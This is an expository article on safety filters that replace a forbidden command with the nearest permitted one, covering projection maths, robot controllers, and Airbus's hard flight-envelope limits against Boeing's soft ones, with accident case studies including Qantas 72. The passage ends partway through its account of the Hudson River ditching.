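# Silently replacing an AI system's forbidden output with the nearest permitted one

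## What it means to execute the nearest permitted action

When a command breaks a rule, some automated systems refuse it, and others carry out the closest command that the rule allows. The *Velocity Smoother* in Nav2, a free software package for robot navigation, works in the second way. It passes speed commands from a route planner to the robot's motors, with a default top speed of 0.5 metres per second. If the planner requests 1 metre per second, the robot drives at 0.5, and no documented setting makes the smoother notify the planner of the change.

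The request for 1 metre per second is the proposed action, which is what a controller, model or pilot requested before any check. The 0.5 that reached the motors is the executed action. The permitted set contains every action that the constraint allows in the present state. It can change from moment to moment, since a speed that is harmless in an empty hall may be dangerous one metre from a wall. A safety filter is a component that checks each proposed action and changes those outside the permitted set. These terms vary between fields. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, calls the proposed and executed actions "desired" and "actual" inputs.

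An intervention occurs whenever a filter makes the executed action differ from the proposed one. It is a silent substitution if nobody reports it to the proposer, the user or the overseer (the person or system responsible for noticing and correcting bad behaviour). It matters which of them stays uninformed. A filter can log every intervention for an auditor and still give the controller no sign that its command changed.

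### Nearest by which measure

Engineers usually write an action as a list of numbers, u. Projection replaces a forbidden u with the permitted action at the smallest distance from it. Leaving out a constant factor, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define the executed action as

the ũ that minimises ‖ũ − u‖², subject to ũ lying in the permitted set.

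The expression ‖ũ − u‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If u is already permitted, the smallest possible sum is zero, so the filter passes u through unchanged.

Suppose two heaters share a circuit that can carry 2 kilowatts, so u1 + u2 ≤ 2, and the thermostat's output is (3, 1), which is 2 over the limit. The nearest permitted action by squared distance is (2, 0), which takes 1 kilowatt from each heater. This turns the second heater off, although its original setting was only 1 kilowatt. Cutting only the first heater would give (1, 1), at a squared distance of 4 instead of 2. If the designer had measured distance by adding the absolute differences, (2, 0) and (1, 1) would tie, because each removes 2 kilowatts in total.

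Suppose the rule instead requires each number to lie between −1 and 1, and the request is still (3, 1). The nearest action is now (1, 1), and a filter can find it by clipping, which replaces any number outside the range with the nearer bound. If the two numbers describe a push along two axes, clipping turns the push from about 18 degrees to 45. Dividing the whole list by 3 gives (1, 0.33) and keeps the direction. By the squared measure, the scaled version is slightly farther from the request, at a distance of 2.11 against 2. By the largest change to any single number, the two are equally near, and by the angle between the lists, the scaled version is much nearer. "Nearest" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a measure, and that choice determines which part of the request the filter preserves.

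This choice arises in ordinary robot software. A wheeled robot that drives at 1 metre per second while turning at 1 radian per second follows a circle with a radius of 1 metre. Clipping only the forward speed to 0.5 shrinks the radius to half a metre. A velocity smoother described on the ROS Wiki, the documentation site of a widely used robotics framework, reduces both speeds by the same factor to keep the turning radius constant. Nav2 offers proportional scaling for its acceleration limits, but leaves it off by default. *Sequential Action Control* (2017) points out that scaling weakens every part of a command even when only one part exceeds its limit. Clipping avoids this but changes the command's direction, which complicates stability analysis, according to *Model Reference Adaptive Control of Systems with Gain Scheduled Reference Models* (2014).

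Some permitted sets have no single nearest action. Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex set, one without dents or holes, because a convex set has only one point closest to any request. The assumption fails when a robot is heading straight for a post. Small, equal swerves to the left and right are equally near the requested action, so the formula does not determine which one to execute.

The nearest permitted action is harder to define when actions are not numbers. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark, allows any distance function in its definition of projection, but warns that there may be no way to define one for discrete actions. Sentences are an example. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea of a safety filter to dialogue and describes a hypothetical assistant whose advice could lead a user to put the wrong bowl in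 a microwave. The filter changes the sentence beforehand to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Most people would call that a small edit, but there is no agreed formula for measuring it.

### Other responses to a forbidden action

Substitution competes with several other responses:

- The system can block the action: refuse it, report the refusal and execute nothing in its place. This suits a bank transfer better than a moving machine, for which doing nothing is also an action with consequences.
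- It can ask a person to decide, which works if the person is available and the situation can wait.
- It can switch to a fixed fallback, such as full braking, that does not depend on the proposal.
- It can return the refusal to the proposer and ask for another attempt. A human or a language model may come up with something better. A fixed formula with the same inputs will produce the same command again.
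- It can execute the action anyway and issue a warning.

Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident that shows how lack of time can rule out some of these. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the pilot was still unconscious. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used a fixed fallback and did not look for the manoeuvre closest to the pilot's control input. Staying close to that input would have had no value here, since the pilot was unconscious.

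An alert operator can benefit considerably when a filter stays close to their input. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that executed the safe action nearest to the driver's input. A second group's filter waited until the last moment, then handed control to a fallback that ignored the driver, and a third group had no help. The closest-action filter intervened more often than the fallback filter, during 30.3% of the driving time against 19.7%, but its average change was smaller, 0.184 against 0.305 on controls that run from −1 to 1. Its drivers felt more in control than those with the fallback, and the two filters did not differ significantly in crashes or excursions off the track. Both filters displayed arrows showing the direction and size of every correction, so the study did not test how drivers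 would respond to the same corrections if they were not shown them.

A robotics experiment suggests the opposite. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm carrying metal objects past charged batteries, where an object close to both terminals at once can cause a short circuit. They compared four responses to a rejected movement: holding still, retreating from the hazard, searching a list of alternatives ordered by closeness to the command, and projection. Compared with retreating, holding still cut the rate of finished tasks by about 30 percentage points without improving safety. The two methods that stayed close to the command left substantially more hazard than retreating did. A plausible reason is that the nearest permitted action lies on the edge of the permitted set, so a small forecasting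 error can carry the arm outside it. The projection was only approximate, which may explain part of the result, but real filters often approximate too.

### Why engineers like substitution

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and passes every safe proposal unchanged. Projection is attractive because it meets both conditions if the permitted set is right, and because it keeps the machine running where blocking would stop it.

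Hobbs and colleagues also stress that the filter need not depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can therefore verify the small filter once and then replace or retrain the large controller behind it without repeating the proof. This is a strong advantage when nobody can verify the controller itself, which is true of two kinds of controller that have become common.

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. In each state it takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to increase its expected total reward over time. A filter complicates this because the reward then depends on the executed action rather than the proposed one.

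A language-model agent is a text-generating model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next step. Any software between the model and the tool can refuse the request or rewrite it.

The strongest argument for filters is that they can guarantee a rule is never broken, but only if the permitted set also excludes actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It still obeys the rule "do not hit the wall", but no action can prevent the crash. For a vehicle that can brake by at most one unit of speed per unit of time, the highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is √(2d), which is 4 at distance 8 and 2 at distance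 2. If the filter permits only accelerations that keep the vehicle at or below that speed, full braking always remains available.

Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version by induction. If a system starts in a state with at least one permitted action, and an action counts as permitted only when every state it can lead to is safe and also offers a permitted action, then the system never runs out of permitted actions. Engineers have several ways to build such sets of actions, including barrier functions, which are formulas that limit how fast a system may approach danger. Predictive filters, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes them, instead check whether a command leaves a workable backup route to a safe state, and if it doesn't, they choose the closest command that does.

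The guarantee depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and it doesn't hold where that model is wrong. *FAITH* (2026) notes that if no action satisfies the constraint, the projection formula does not pick the least harmful one. The designer has to add a separate rule for that case. In the battery experiment, no action satisfied the constraint in 9% of the projection filter's interventions, and the arm held still. The guarantee also covers only safety. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) says that such a filter need not control the system well.

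### Where a substitution can go wrong

Projection enforces a badly drawn boundary just as exactly as a good one. Cao and colleagues compared a rule that keeps the metal object 40 millimetres away from each terminal with one that only forbids it from being close to both at once. On the same recorded movements, the first would have rejected 41.9% of the robot's actions and the second 3.7%. Most of the practical difference disappeared once they tuned each rule's margin separately, so the choice of margin can matter more than the logic of the rule. Some newer filters have no explicit boundary. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a person states the constraint in ordinary language and a trained network estimates whether an action satisfies it.

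The formula keeps the change small at each step but ignores where the sequence of steps leads. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied robots controlled by a model that takes in camera images and written instructions. A projection filter kept the robots clear of obstacles, but its corrections pushed them into positions that the training examples hardly covered, where the model's next proposals were unreliable. Training on more varied ways of completing the same tasks helped a great deal. In the best case, 90% of runs finished both safely and successfully, compared with none for the ordinary policies.

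In the setting of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the learning program gets no sign that a filter exists. Overseers can also miss the change. A log of executed actions would show the two heaters at (2, 0) whether the thermostat had requested (3, 1), (5, 3) or (2, 0) itself. By contrast, the requirements for Auto GCAS state that the system must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and when it ends, and must record data about each one.

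An operator cannot override a hard limit while the system works normally, but can deliberately push past a soft limit, which only warns and resists. Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. During its development, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them without its protection when they needed it.

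## Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft limits

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, disagree about whether a pilot should be able to exceed a limit. The question became pressing when computers replaced control cables. In an older airliner, pulling the control column moves a cable that runs the length of the fuselage and opens a hydraulic valve. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure the position of the pilot's controls, and computers use it to calculate a command, which they send electrically to the hydraulic actuators. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire on a large scale with the A320 in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in the 1990s.

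A computer in that position can act as a safety filter. The proposed action is the position of the pilot's controls, and the executed action is the movement of the control surfaces. The permitted set is the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft stays controllable and intact. Engineers call the filter flight-envelope protection, and it deals with five main quantities:

- Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift grows with it up to a point, beyond which the airflow breaks away, lift drops and the aircraft stalls.
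- Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in level flight. At 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight.
- Bank is how far the aircraft tilts to one side.
- Pitch is how far the nose points above or below the horizon.
- Speed has an upper limit because the forces of the air on the structure grow with it.

Standing US airliner rules do not cover these filters, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for each new model. It was still doing so in 2023, when it issued *Special Conditions* for the A321neo XLR. Most of the Airbus figures in the table come from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the A380. Two other works describe what the 777 does at the same boundaries: *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, and *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the Air Line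 Pilots Association, a pilots' union.

| Quantity | Airbus, with everything working | Boeing 777, with everything working |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 2.5 g upwards, −1 g downwards (flaps retracted) | Column force rises, but the pilot can exceed 2.5 g |
| Bank | 67°, or 45° above the normal maximum speed | Wheel force rises past a set angle, but the pilot can overpower it |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | At low speed, a display marks the pitch at which a stall is near |
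| Angle of attack | A maximum set below the stall | Column force rises and the column shakes, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Speed | The pilot cannot exceed the maximum design speed | Column force rises and warnings sound, but the pilot can fly faster |

The FAA mostly worried that Airbus's limits might be too tight. It did not require a load-factor limiter, but if the plane had one, it had to leave the pilot at least 2.5 g (2 g with flaps extended). The bank limiter had to allow at least 65 degrees.

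### A full pull in an Airbus

Suppose an Airbus is descending at 300 knots when a terrain warning sounds. The pilot pulls the sidestick, a small one-handed lever beside the seat, all the way back. The aircraft is in normal law, the set of control rules that applies while everything works. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, explain that the computer treats the stick's position as a request for a load factor. It does not treat it as a request for a particular elevator angle. (The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose.)

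The aircraft reaches the angle-of-attack limit first at low speed and the load-factor limit first at high speed, because lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of speed. Let V1 be the speed at which the wing, at its maximum permitted angle of attack, can just carry the aircraft's weight. At speed V it can carry (V/V1)² times the weight. This reaches the load-factor limit of 2.5 when V is √2.5, or about 1.58, times V1. If V1 is 130 knots, the changeover comes at about 205 knots.

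At 300 knots, therefore, the elevator moves to raise the nose, and the computer then limits its deflection to hold 2.5 g while the stick stays fully back, which is clipping applied to a single number. As the aircraft slows in the climb, the wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack, to produce the same lift. Past a threshold angle, the control law changes so that the stick's position commands an angle of attack, with full back commanding the maximum permitted. The pilot then cannot request a forbidden angle, so the computer has nothing to clip.

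When the angle of attack reaches a set value, a function called alpha floor also raises the engines to full thrust, wherever the pilot has set the thrust levers.

Terry Lutz, a test pilot who worked for Airbus, described a demonstration of this in a talk, Flight Test Safety's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022). At about 220 knots in an A380, a visiting pilot would pull the stick fully back without touching the thrust levers. Alpha floor engaged, and the aircraft climbed and settled. The visitor then held the stick in a back corner to request maximum pull and maximum roll together. The A380 flew a steady turn at about 30 degrees of bank and 210 knots.

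That is far short of the 67-degree bank limit. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ. At 67 degrees this is 2.56, almost exactly the load-factor limit, but at 210 knots the wing probably couldn't supply it without passing the angle-of-attack limit, which may explain the difference. When two requests conflict, the designers have to decide which one takes priority. The FAA's conditions require that limits acting together not produce "adverse priority".

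Lombaerts and colleagues call Airbus's sidesticks passive, meaning that they do not stiffen as a limit approaches. The pilot also cannot tell from the stick how much of a pull the computer withheld. The two pilots' sticks are not mechanically connected, so neither pilot feels the other's input. The FAA accepted that the A380 needs no separate stall warning in normal operation, because the limiter prevents the stall.

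Airbus makes the limit hard to feel partly on purpose. According to the Flight Test Safety talk, its engineers set the maximum angle of attack so that shaking at the pilot's seat stays within 0.2 g. A pilot who felt heavy shaking might think the aircraft was about to stall and ease off the stick, which would be the wrong response when trying to clear a mountain.

The FAA did require a warning in one situation. Pilots cannot tell from a sidestick where the control surfaces are, so the aircraft must warn the crew if the surfaces, without a crew command, come so close to their limits that safe flight requires a specific response.

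### The same pull in a Boeing 777

The 777 kept the traditional column and wheel, with a mechanical link between the captain's controls and the first officer's, so each pilot feels the other's movements. But no cable connects the column to the elevator. Bartley explains that the computers treat a pull on the column as a command for a pitch rate at low speed and for a load factor at high speed, much as in an Airbus.

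The 777's computers also bring the aircraft back towards a reference speed that the pilot sets with the trim switches. If the aircraft slows below that speed, the nose drops unless the pilot keeps pulling on the column. The pilot can normally stop having to pull by setting a lower reference speed, but it cannot be set below a fixed minimum. To fly slower than that minimum, the pilot has to keep pulling considerably harder. Training notes on SmartCockpit, a website for pilots, describe a similar arrangement on the 787.

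If the pilot keeps pulling, the column shakes, and at low speed a marker on the display shows how much further the nose can rise. A pilot who ignores these warnings can stall the aircraft. Past a set bank angle, an actuator pushes the wheel back, but the pilot can override it by pushing harder. Bartley calls Boeing's method "envelope protection" and Airbus's "envelope limiting".

Boeing's terrain escape therefore leaves more to the pilot. In the procedure Rogers quotes, the pilot applies maximum thrust, levels the wings, raises the nose to 20 degrees and retracts the speed brakes (panels that add drag), then keeps the nose just below the pitch angle at which the control column shakes. In Airbus's procedure, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and applies full thrust, and the speed brakes then retract automatically.

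Rogers found that the 777's soft limit gave pilots no specific warning at 2.5 g, only a general increase in column force, so a pilot could pass the design limit without knowing it. The FAA later wrote that if a manufacturer sets the load-factor limit above the structural design limit, the controller should have a "very positive tactile feel" to deter pilots from passing it by accident.

Computers interpret the pilot's commands in both Airbus and Boeing aircraft, despite the popular summary that computers fly an Airbus and pilots fly a Boeing. The two designs differ in whether the pilot or the computer has final authority at a limit, and in whether the pilot can feel the limit through the controls. But not all of Boeing's limits are soft. On the 777, the pilot cannot trim below the minimum reference speed, but can still fly slower by pulling back on the control column.

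Engine thrust is a clearer example. Rogers reports that Boeing sold the 777 with one engine type at several thrust ratings, and that crews with the lower rating could not reach the higher one even in an emergency. In a 777 simulator, aircraft with 74,000 pounds of thrust per engine lost an average of 380 feet in one kind of sudden wind change after take-off, compared with 200 feet for aircraft with 90,000 pounds. McDonnell Douglas chose a soft limit for its MD-90, which let a pilot push the throttles through a bar to get emergency thrust.

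Hardware may also explain part of Airbus's choice. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, which suggested that increasing resistance works poorly on a controller that moves only a short distance. Airbus uses a small sidestick, so it may have had no good way to build a soft limit.

### What happens after a failure

Airbus's limits are hard only while enough of the system works. Airbus stated in 2023 that its protections survive any single failure but that some combinations of failures can remove them. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, lists the loss of a flight control computer or an air-data unit among the faults that can degrade the system. The levels below normal law are alternate law, direct law and a mechanical backup.

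Lombaerts and colleagues wrote in 2016 that alternate law removes the angle-of-attack and bank protections but keeps the load-factor limit. A full pull that gives a safe climb in normal law can then stall the aircraft. In another article from 2023, Airbus acknowledged that pilots in alternate law have to keep the aircraft's limits in mind themselves. It also said that since 2020 it had been adding alerts and protections that still work in that mode.

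The 777 has three modes, which Boeing calls normal, secondary and direct. Only normal mode has the protections. The computers switch to secondary mode after serious faults such as a total loss of air data. In direct mode, simpler electronics translate the position of the pilot's controls directly into movement of the control surfaces. The pilot can select direct mode at any time with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. Losing the protections is a smaller change for a 777 pilot than for an Airbus pilot, because the 777 pilot could always stall the aircraft, though the warning forces on the controls disappear.

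Airbus has no equivalent switch. The load-factor limit on the A380 applies in both normal and alternate law, and the FAA notes that the pilot cannot override it. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 cover a similar limit. Since faults in the air-data units can take an Airbus out of normal law, a crew could in principle remove some protections by switching off the right units. They would have to work out which ones, possibly while the aircraft is behaving alarmingly.

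The FAA has accepted a higher failure rate for a safety system on the condition that the crew is alerted when the system fails. Airbus wanted to design the A380 with a smaller margin between its cruising speed and its maximum design speed, because a filter would prevent the pilot from overspeeding. Boeing, the only company to comment on the draft conditions, argued that the filter should fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours, the standard applied to the 777. The FAA instead allowed up to one failure in 1,000 hours, a rate 100 times higher, provided that the aircraft alerts the pilots to the failure, they then slow down, and the airline does not dispatch the aircraft with a broken filter. It noted that Boeing had not presented such alerts when the 777 was certified.

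### The argument for hard limits

A pilot who sees a mountain ahead needs the steepest climb the aircraft can manage. Pulling too gently loses some of that climb, but pulling too hard stalls the wing. In an aircraft with conventional controls, the pilot has to stay at the edge of the stall while speed, thrust and control forces all change, which Rogers calls "quite difficult". Investigators of the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, calculated that a perfect pull could have put the aircraft 300 feet above the point where it hit the mountain. A hard limit lets the pilot get close to that performance by pulling the stick to its stop, with no reason to hesitate.

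John Lauber, the head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued for hard limits in Aviation Today in 1999. A typical airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career, and few experience anything near 2.5 g in training. Lauber saw no reason to let such pilots fly in a part of the envelope they had never experienced. Pulling an extra half g at the wrong moment could turn an approaching stall into an actual one.

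Airbus's second argument is that pilots don't need the extra authority if the aircraft prevents the emergency. Both sides cited a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which tore off parts of the tail, but landed safely. Rogers took this as proof that pilots sometimes need more than 2.5 g. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and would never have entered the dive.

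According to the FAA, Airbus also found in published research that pilots rarely if ever use the extra load factor to avoid collisions. It concluded that other features of its system would have prevented most, if not all, of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the limit during recovery. The finding about collisions is hard to dismiss because it describes what pilots did. The conclusion about upsets is the manufacturer's judgement of what its own system would have prevented, and it covers only the kinds of upset already on record.

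### The argument for letting pilots push through

Rogers objected mainly that nobody can list every emergency in advance. A hard limit guards against pilot error but exposes the aircraft to errors by the designer, who is not on board to correct them. Rogers also doubted that software the pilot could not overrule was compatible with US rules, which make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft.

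The F-16 fighter is the best example, because its makers also chose hard limits. During testing, one aircraft settled into a deep stall, balanced at a very high angle of attack from which the controls could not recover it. The pilot had to use a recovery parachute. Recorded data later showed that rocking the stick had moved the nose slightly, while the flight control system opposed the pilot's inputs. The engineers added a switch that gives the pilot direct control of the horizontal tail. According to the Flight Test Safety talk, instructors could then take pilots up to practise the deep stall and recovery.

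This partly answers Lauber's objection that there were no data on which to base procedures or training for an override button in airliners. The F-16's engineers had no such data either until the aircraft got into trouble. But they gave the switch to fighter pilots for one repeatable situation, whereas an airline pilot would have to recognise an unfamiliar emergency and decide within seconds that the limiter was making it worse.

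False sensor readings also cause trouble. Rogers describes lightning welding both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place, which led to false stall warnings. If a filter relies on such vanes and the pilot cannot override it, it may block a safe climb or landing speed.

Redundant sensors can protect against one faulty reading but may not protect against two. According to Bartley, the 777's computers use the middle reading from three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If the true height is 200 feet and one altimeter shows 500, the computers still use 200, but if two show 500, they use 500. The FAA requires that a sensor failure in the A380 not reduce a limit so far that safe manoeuvring becomes impossible. A pilot override would provide a second defence if engineers had overlooked a way for that to happen.

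Ice or damage can also shrink the true envelope. Airbus tests its settings with artificial ice on the wings, but Lombaerts and colleagues point out that the limits stay fixed afterward. They designed a filter that recalculates its limits in flight and pushes back through the sidestick. Airline crews who tried it in a simulator found it helpful, though the study did not compare hard limits with soft ones.

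The most quoted argument concerns the strength of the aircraft. Regulations require the structure to withstand 50% more than the 2.5 g limit before it fails, which is 3.75 g. The pull-out from a dive shows how much this could matter. At a constant speed V and load factor n, an aircraft diving at angle θ loses this much height before it levels off:

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ) / (n − 1)]

In a 30-degree dive at 300 knots, the formula gives an altitude loss of about 680 feet at 2.5 g and 380 feet at 3.75 g. It assumes that the aircraft reaches the load factor instantly, so real losses would be greater. Still, a difference of 300 feet can easily determine whether the aircraft is bent or destroyed. Rogers pointed out that hitting the ground damages the structure more than excess load does.

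Rogers calculated that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g. At take-off weight, the structure can carry 2.5 × 1.5 × 169,750 pounds, or about 636,600 pounds, and dividing that by a landing weight of 130,000 pounds gives 4.9. Rogers conceded that no engineering analysis supported the figure. Fixed parts such as the engines also pull on their mounts in proportion to the load factor, regardless of how much fuel the aircraft has burned. By the speed rule given earlier, the wing cannot produce more than 2.5 g below about 1.58 times V1, so a higher software limit would not help an aircraft flying slower than that.

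Rogers wanted to combine the two designs. A full pull would bring the aircraft quickly to its normal limits, as in an Airbus, and a separate action would remove them. In one version, pressing a button on the sidestick would raise the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g, and pressing it again would raise it to 3.5 g. Rogers's committee also wanted to make the 777 more like an Airbus by having its computers detect an abrupt pull and automatically deliver the best available performance.

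### Flight tests of the terrain escape

Rogers's team compared the designs by flying simulated terrain escapes in a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle and an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse. In some runs, the pilot made a set control movement and held it, to test the aircraft alone. In others, the pilot aimed for a target and corrected along the way.

When pilots made set movements, neither aircraft had a clear advantage. The 777 could reach higher pitch rates and load factors, and spent less time below its starting altitude, but did not necessarily lose less height. When pilots aimed for a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. The pilots found both aircraft easier to handle in this manoeuvre than conventional airliners.

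How hard the pilot pulled made a clear difference. Many airlines wanted one escape procedure for their whole fleet, so they taught pilots to raise the nose at 3 degrees per second, a rate suited to older aircraft. In the A330, a full pull raised the nose at about 6 degrees per second. Lutz, who flew in the tests, said in the Flight Test Safety talk that the A330 spent 5.3 seconds below its starting altitude with a full pull and 7.8 seconds with the slower one. By the time the slower pull had brought the aircraft back to that altitude, the full pull would have put it 115 feet higher. A harder pull also generally worked better in the 777.

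Yet Rogers found that none of the US airlines flying these Airbus models followed Airbus's full-pull procedure, because none thought it prudent. A hard limit helps little if its users don't trust it, and these airlines trained their pilots to hold back, which gave up the limiter's main benefit of letting pilots pull without restraint.

Despite these results, the evaluation team preferred the 777's soft limits, and the report calls this preference a subjective judgement. The team based it on the possibility of emergencies that designers had not foreseen, which no planned test could measure. The tests also did not probe either design's weak points. Experienced test pilots flew them and knew what was coming, so the tests could not show how a startled airline crew would handle a soft limit, and nobody fed the A330's limiter false data.

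### What the accident rates can show

Accident records should include situations that planned tests miss. Airbus reported in 2023 that accidents caused by loss of control in flight had fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. That figure combines hard and soft limits, because Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft. It also compares newer aircraft with older ones, which differ in their displays and autopilots as well as their protections.

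A chart in the Flight Test Safety talk covers only Airbus aircraft, up to about 2010. The older wide-body models' fatal accident rate stayed roughly flat, while the fly-by-wire family's rate fell steeply after several early A320 accidents. Looking only at Airbus removes differences between manufacturers, but there is no soft-limit Airbus to compare, and pilots and airlines were also gaining experience with the new aircraft as the rate fell.

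The evidence that some form of protection addresses a real problem is stronger. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) drew on a study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents. In six of them, the crew lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and excessive bank then played a part. CAST recommended bank-angle protection for fly-by-wire airliner programmes launched after January 1, 2015. The 777's resisting wheel and Airbus's fixed maximum bank angle both address excessive bank.

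Comparing Airbus's and Boeing's fly-by-wire fleets directly would come closer to isolating the effect of hard versus soft limits. But loss-of-control accidents in modern airliners are so rare that one or two crashes could change which fleet looks safer. The fleets also differ in whether the two pilots' controls move together, which affects how quickly one pilot notices the other's mistake.

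## Four flights that tested the limits

Flight recorders can often show what a limit did on a particular flight, which accident rates cannot. They store the position of the pilot's controls and the movement of the elevators, so investigators can compare what the pilot commanded with what the aircraft did. On three Airbus flights, a hard limit worked against the pilots at a critical moment, although on one it also protected the aircraft. On a fourth flight, a Boeing 747's autopilot masked a growing problem until the aircraft rolled over and dived.

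### Qantas 72: a limit that acted on a false reading

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet, in clear air, when its nose suddenly dropped without any input from the pilots. The flight control computers had calculated a dangerously high angle of attack and moved the elevators to prevent a stall. The wing was actually meeting the air at about 2 degrees, which is normal in cruise. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how one faulty unit out of three could cause this.

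Three vanes on the fuselage measure the A330's angle of attack, and each sends its reading through a separate air data unit. For most measurements the computers used the middle of the three values, as the 777's do with its altimeters. Angle of attack was an exception. Two of the vanes sit close together on the right side, so when the aircraft slips sideways both can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right, and added some checks:

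- If vane 1 or vane 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted for more than 1 second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third vane.

Under these rules, two short errors were dangerous if the second was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. A single error did no harm, whether short or long. Unit 1 began sending brief false values labelled as valid two minutes before the dive, and two of them eventually fell into the dangerous pattern. In the simulation that reproduced the recorded elevator movement, unit 1 was giving 50.6 degrees at the end of the wait and unit 2 was giving the correct 2.3, for an average of about 26. The middle of the three readings would have been close to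 2.3.

The computers responded by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The hard limit, angle-of-attack protection, contributed 4 of those degrees. The other 6 came from a separate correction for the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. A larger error would have done less damage, because above 30 degrees the computers would have left normal law, which would have switched off the protection.

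The captain immediately pulled the sidestick back, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The captain was proposing nose-up while the aircraft executed nose-down. The aircraft lost about 150 feet before it responded and 690 feet in all. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, more gently, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. This second event triggered enough internal fault checks to put the aircraft into alternate law, which lacks the angle-of-attack protection, so a third push of the same strength was unlikely.

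Most of the information the crew received was of no use to them. The autopilot had disconnected, the captain's speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, and the aircraft was sounding both stall and overspeed warnings, which describe opposite problems. Caution messages kept scrolling up the screen with a chime the pilots could not silence. One message reported a fault in the part of unit 1 that tracks the aircraft's position and attitude, but before the first dive none indicated that the flight controls might be affected. Between the dives, messages reported faults in two of the flight control computers, but none identified unit 1's air data as the cause. The A330 does not display angle of attack to its pilots, so they could not see the false value either.

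Switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have prevented the first dive. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect the crew to work this out in two minutes. Airbus then issued a procedure for the fault, and when another Qantas A330 developed it that December, the crew switched the air data off within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive.

The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. That crew had false stall warnings for half an hour, but the computers filtered out the bad values and the flight path did not change. Mechanics later tested the unit and found nothing wrong. The ATSB thought it was reasonable not to have investigated further at the time, since faults in one of several redundant units are common. But the filter's success on that flight was partly why nobody looked for its weakness.

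Investigators blamed the combination of the faulty unit and a design limitation in the software. Airbus had introduced the averaging method in 1991 or 1992 to fix a different problem found in test flights, and did not find the limitation in its reviews, safety analysis or simulations. The ATSB suggested that systematically checking how the method handled all kinds of input, especially when it switched modes, could probably have found it. Airbus has since redesigned the method. The limit itself was sensible, because an aircraft that really was at 26 degrees would have needed its nose pushed down. But a filter that correctly enforces a good rule can still cause an accident if its estimate of the aircraft's state is wrong.

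### Weakened commands on the Hudson and at Bilbao

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain glided it onto the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

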